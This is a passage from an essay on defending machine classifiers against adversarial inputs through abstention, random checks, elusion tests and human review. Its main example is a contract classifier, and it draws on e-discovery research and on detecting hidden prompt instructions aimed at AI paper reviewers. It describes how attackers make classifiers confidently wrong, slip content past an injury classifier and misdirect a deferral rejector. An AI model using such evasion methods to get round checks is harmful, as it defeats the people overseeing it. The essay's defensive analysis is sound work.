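Xin and colleagues also tried the larger Prompt Guard 2 as a filter and rejected every paper that it flagged. They report that this wrongly rejected 88.1% of the acceptable papers, but that figure is probably the share of attacks that the detector missed. In their appendix, it rose to 93.8% when they raised the detector's threshold so that it flagged fewer papers. That change should have reduced wrongful rejections and increased missed attacks. Either way, the detector would be of little use to a conference.

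An author may not need hidden instructions to get higher scores from AI reviewers. Xin and colleagues cite work by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) in which rewriting a paper in a different style was enough. A detector would find no instruction in such a paper, or in a contract whose renewal clause is merely hard to recognise.

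## What human review adds

A company that doesn't fully trust its classifier can have a lawyer read some of the contracts. It might choose the contracts the classifier labels with low confidence, a random sample, or every contract in a category where mistakes are expensive. A supplier can influence the classifier's confidence, but not which contracts are in the random sample. He usually has to change the deal itself to move a contract out of a category where mistakes are expensive.

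### Abstaining when unsure

A classifier that abstains passes some inputs to a person instead of answering. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions in programs that read printed characters. Suppose a missed renewal clause costs the company $20,000 and a lawyer's reading costs $50. If the classifier gives a contract a probability p of containing the clause, leaving the contract unread costs $20,000p on average, so the lawyer should read it whenever p is above 0.25%. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that this kind of confidence rule is optimal if the distribution of inputs is known.

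An attacker changes that distribution. Once he has found a wording that the classifier gets wrong, he can keep searching until the classifier is also confident in its wrong answer. The violent death that a researcher got past the injury classifier scored 0.10%, which is also below the 0.25% threshold.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain, on handwritten letters. It rejected 21% of ordinary letters and misclassified only 0.02%. The attacker then found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, with one pixel slightly changed in each copy. On a test set that was half ordinary letters and half copies, SelectiveNet rejected only 24%, and its reported error rate was 76.78%. That rate presumably describes the copies alone, because the network misclassified almost none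 of the ordinary letters.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily help human reviewers catch more of a classifier's errors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many versions of it on images and found that several raised robust accuracy but made the network worse at ranking its answers by uncertainty. Suppose suppliers attack 100 contracts and the lawyer has time to read only the 20 that the classifier is least sure of. If the classifier gets 30 wrong and the lawyer reads 18 of those, 12 errors go unread. A more robust classifier might get only 25 wrong, but if the lawyer reads just 5 of those, 20 errors go unread.

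Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that also penalises changes in the network's confidence under attack, and they report a better balance of robustness and uncertainty than with earlier methods. They tested it with AutoAttack, which searches for wrong answers but not specifically for ones that would get past the network's rejection rule.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models people who alter their features to get a better classification. It proves that in this model, optimal abstention never leaves the decision-maker worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining, because the decision-maker could always choose never to abstain. But a company's optimal rule has to account for how suppliers will respond to it, and a fixed confidence threshold doesn't do that.

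### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a guarantee of the kind that Montasser describes, for a classifier that can reject inputs. The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the method can then replace any number of the n inputs in a new batch with anything. The learner then examines the whole batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to reject.

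To choose which inputs to reject, the method looks for another rule that agrees with the classifier h on every training example but disagrees with h on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. The true rule is always a candidate because it fits the training examples perfectly. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. The method also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

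With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the classifier accepts and gets wrong is at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules. The same limit applies to the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. For a very simple class with d = 10 and δ = 1%, the formula gives:

| Labelled examples, and inputs in the batch | Limit on errors and on ordinary inputs rejected |
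|---|---|
| 3,000 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 5.9% |
| 4.6 million | 1.0% |

A company with 3,000 contracts a year would get almost nothing from this guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do much better, because the limit can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, not 1/n. The guarantee also assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below about 3.5%.

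The limit on rejections covers only ordinary inputs. If the attacker replaces 60 of 3,000 contracts, the classifier is also allowed to reject all 60, which is what the company wants.

The guarantee does not rule out an error on a single hidden contract, because one error in 3,000 is 0.03% of the batch, far below any limit in the table. The learner can choose a smaller ε, but this raises the limit on rejected ordinary inputs. Setting ε low enough to rule out one error in 3,000 pushes that limit above 100%.

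The idea behind the method is more useful than the guarantee. In the experiment with handwritten letters, a simple version trained a second classifier to tell the new batch from the training data and rejected whatever was clearly new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. Three thousand near-identical copies stand out in a batch even if each one looks normal alone. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the check can be useful in retrospect. A company can't delay signing until it has a large batch, but it could check last year's contracts together and find a clause before the renewal date.

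### Attacks on the choice of reader

Some systems use learning to defer, in which a separate program called a rejector sends each input either to the main model or to whichever of several experts is predicted to do best. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the rejector. The test used photographs in 100 categories and three simulated experts, one deliberately weak.

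| System | No attack | Attack that misdirects images | Attack that sends images to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rejector | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Hardened rejector | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The attack didn't affect how well any expert read an image, so misdirection alone caused the loss of more than 55 points. Hardening the rejector with a form of adversarial training recovered most of that loss but lowered performance on ordinary images by almost 6 points. The same developers designed both the attacks and the defence. Unlike the simulated experts, real ones might also notice that they had received the wrong kind of case.

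A supplier could exploit a similar weakness if the company sends software contracts to one lawyer and leases to another. Montreuil and colleagues also point out that an attacker can overload an expert. If a lawyer has time for ten contracts a day and the classifier sends her fifty, she has to skip some or read faster.

### Random checks

A random check works the same way whether the classifier is good or bad. If a lawyer reads each contract with probability 5%, the chance that she reads at least one of k planted contracts is

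1 − 0.95^k

She also has to recognise a disguised clause when she reads one. If she does so only half the time, the 0.95 in the formula becomes 0.975.

| Planted contracts | Chance of catching one, perfect reader | Chance of catching one, reader who recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

These figures stay the same whatever the supplier learns about the classifier, provided that he can't predict which contracts will be drawn. They do depend on how often he repeats the same disguise. Once the lawyer finds one disguised clause, she can search for the same wording elsewhere and reread everything from that supplier. A random check is therefore good protection against someone who uses the same disguise sixty times. If he uses it only once, the company would have to read 95% of its contracts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

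A small chance of discovery can still deter a supplier if the penalty is large. Suppose he gains G if a hidden clause goes unread and loses P if the lawyer finds it. If there is a 5% chance that the lawyer checks the contract, and a check always finds the clause, the attempt pays on average when 0.95G is more than 0.05P, so P has to exceed 19 times G to deter him. Losing a major customer might cost that much, but being asked to delete the clause would not.

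### Testing the discarded documents

Lawyers use a similar check in technology-assisted review, called an elusion test. After the classifier labels some documents irrelevant and discards them, the lawyers read a random sample of these to see what it missed. If a share r of the discarded documents is relevant, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no relevant documents is (1 − r)^3000, which is 5% when r is about 0.1%. If the lawyers find no relevant documents in a sample of that size, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the discarded documents are relevant.

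In a set of 900,000 discarded documents, that is up to 900 relevant ones. If the review had found 2,100 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 70% (2,100 out of 3,000), which is still within the range that parties commonly accept.

This test can reveal a classifier that has missed thousands of documents, for example because someone trained it to ignore all mailing-list emails. The test can't rule out a small number of hidden documents. Each document has a 1 in 300 chance of being in a sample of 3,000 from 900,000. If the discarded set held the 21 mailing-list emails that Qualcomm failed to hand over, the sample would include at least one about 7% of the time. A larger classifier or more training data wouldn't change that figure, because it depends only on the sizes of the sample and the set.

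The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every relevant document in the sample. If they recognise 59% of them, the upper limit rises from 900 to about 1,500, and if they recognise only 25%, to about 3,600. Reviewers in a large legal exercise have recognised relevant documents at rates this low.

### How well reviewers read

Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, the number of documents both mark as relevant divided by the number at least one marks as relevant. If two lawyers each mark 100 documents and 60 documents are on both lists, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%. Ellen Voorhees found overlaps of 42% to 49% among professional information analysts. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams review 5,000 documents from a corporate merger and found an overlap of 28%. Each team's overlap with the original lawyers' selection was about 16%.

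Low overlap doesn't show who is right. A better test came from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, NIST's annual document search exercise. Law students and professional reviewers read samples of about 7,000 documents per topic from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Two teams, from the search firm H5 and the University of Waterloo, searched the whole collection with software and read only part of it. A senior lawyer settled disputes about which documents were relevant.

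| Subject of the request | Recall, manual | Recall, assisted | Precision, manual | Precision, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
| Football and gambling | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
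| Average | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall is not statistically significant. Most of the reviewers' errors were plain mistakes. Of 211 relevant documents that they missed on two of the topics, 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading and only 4% were debatable. For example, one reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 that morning.

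The comparison probably makes assisted review look better than it generally is. It includes only two of eleven teams, selected as the most likely to beat manual review, and one of the people who made it had worked on Waterloo's system. At Waterloo, software chose what people should read, and people read every document the team submitted, so the comparison is not between people and software.

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, argue that proponents have exaggerated such results. In their own data, classifiers missed a substantial share of the documents that lawyers later used as trial exhibits, and combining a classifier with expert readers brought precision close to 100%. The exhibits are a biased test, because an important document that the lawyers overlooked could not become an exhibit. But Keeling and colleagues use classifiers in almost all their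 own cases, and their main recommendation is that people check the output, which the Waterloo team did.

None of these reviewers faced a document that someone had disguised. The Enron employees who wrote about shredding weren't trying to mislead a reviewer years later. A supplier's lawyer can word a clause so that a tired reader misses it. The reader may also be less alert because such clauses are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching images miss far more targets when targets are rare.

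### What sways a reader

A reader who sees the classifier's verdict first is no longer an independent check. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to just under half. If a lawyer defers to a label of "no renewal clause" in the same way, a supplier who fools the classifier is more likely to fool her too.

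The company can avoid this by hiding the label until the lawyer has recorded her own answer. Hiding the label is harder when the lawyer reads only the contracts that the classifier is unsure of, because she knows why she received them. If she reads a random sample instead, the company can also add a few contracts containing clauses it has disguised itself, and count how many she finds to estimate her recognition rate, at least for the disguises it can think of.

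Image alterations designed to fool classifiers can also influence people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) computed alterations that fooled a group of image classifiers and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong category the attack targeted. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used alterations as small as 2 brightness levels out of 255. They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

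Attacked images affect people much less than they affect classifiers. They can slightly shift a person's choice between two pictures, but they can make a classifier mistake a vase for a cat. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, people still recognised most of the attacked images that the best network got wrong. Even so, the effects on people show that their errors are not fully independent of a classifier's. The dependence is probably stronger for contracts, because vague drafting can confuse both a lawyer and a language model, but gibberish or an instruction addressed to an AI system would mislead only the model.

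### Matching the reading to the stakes

Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, report how fast people review legal documents. Reviewers in the 2006 TREC exercise averaged about 25 documents an hour, and one estimate of the industry average is 50 to 60. At these rates, reading 900,000 documents would take 15,000 to 36,000 hours, and reading a sample of 3,000 would take 50 to 120. The Waterloo team spent about 30 hours on each topic.

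Contracts take longer, since a lawyer who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes for a contract of 5,000 words. The table compares ways to use her time, assuming the company receives 3,000 contracts a year and she recognises 80% of disguised clauses.

| What the lawyer reads | Hours a year | Chance of catching one hidden clause |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% that the classifier is least sure of | 50 | Near zero if the supplier can make the classifier confident |
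| A random 5% | 50 | 4% |
| The most valuable 10% | 100 | 80% in that group, zero elsewhere |
| Everything | 1,000 | 80% |

Reviewing the uncertain cases still helps catch ordinary mistakes, because most suppliers aren't trying to fool anyone. For a spam filter, where each error does little harm and attackers repeat themselves, reviewing the uncertain cases and a random sample may be enough. The random sample gives the owner a chance to notice a new kind of attack that the filter scores as harmless with high confidence.

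Where mistakes are expensive, the company should read every contract in the category and define the category by something a supplier can't easily change. "Contracts that the classifier links to renewal" is a bad definition because it leaves the decision to the classifier. "Contracts worth more than $100,000" is better, but a supplier might split one large contract into several small ones, so the company should add up the value of each supplier's contracts.

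To set the limit, let q be the share of contracts that hide a clause the classifier misses, and let L be the loss from missing one. At $50 a reading and 80% recognition, reading every contract pays if

0.8 × q × L > 50

If one contract in a thousand hides such a clause, this is true when L is above $62,500. But the company is unlikely to know q. Even if the lawyer recognises every hidden clause, finding none in a year's random sample of 150 contracts is compatible with a rate of up to 2%. At that rate, the limit would be about $3,100. A cautious company would start with a low limit and raise it as several years of checks find no hidden clauses.

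In litigation, one hidden document can decide the case, but reading everything is usually too expensive. The parties can agree to read all the email of the few people closest to the dispute, however the classifier scores it, and use an elusion test on the rest, which means reading a random sample of the documents the classifier rejected. The requesting party has good reason to ask that someone other than its opponent draw and read that sample.
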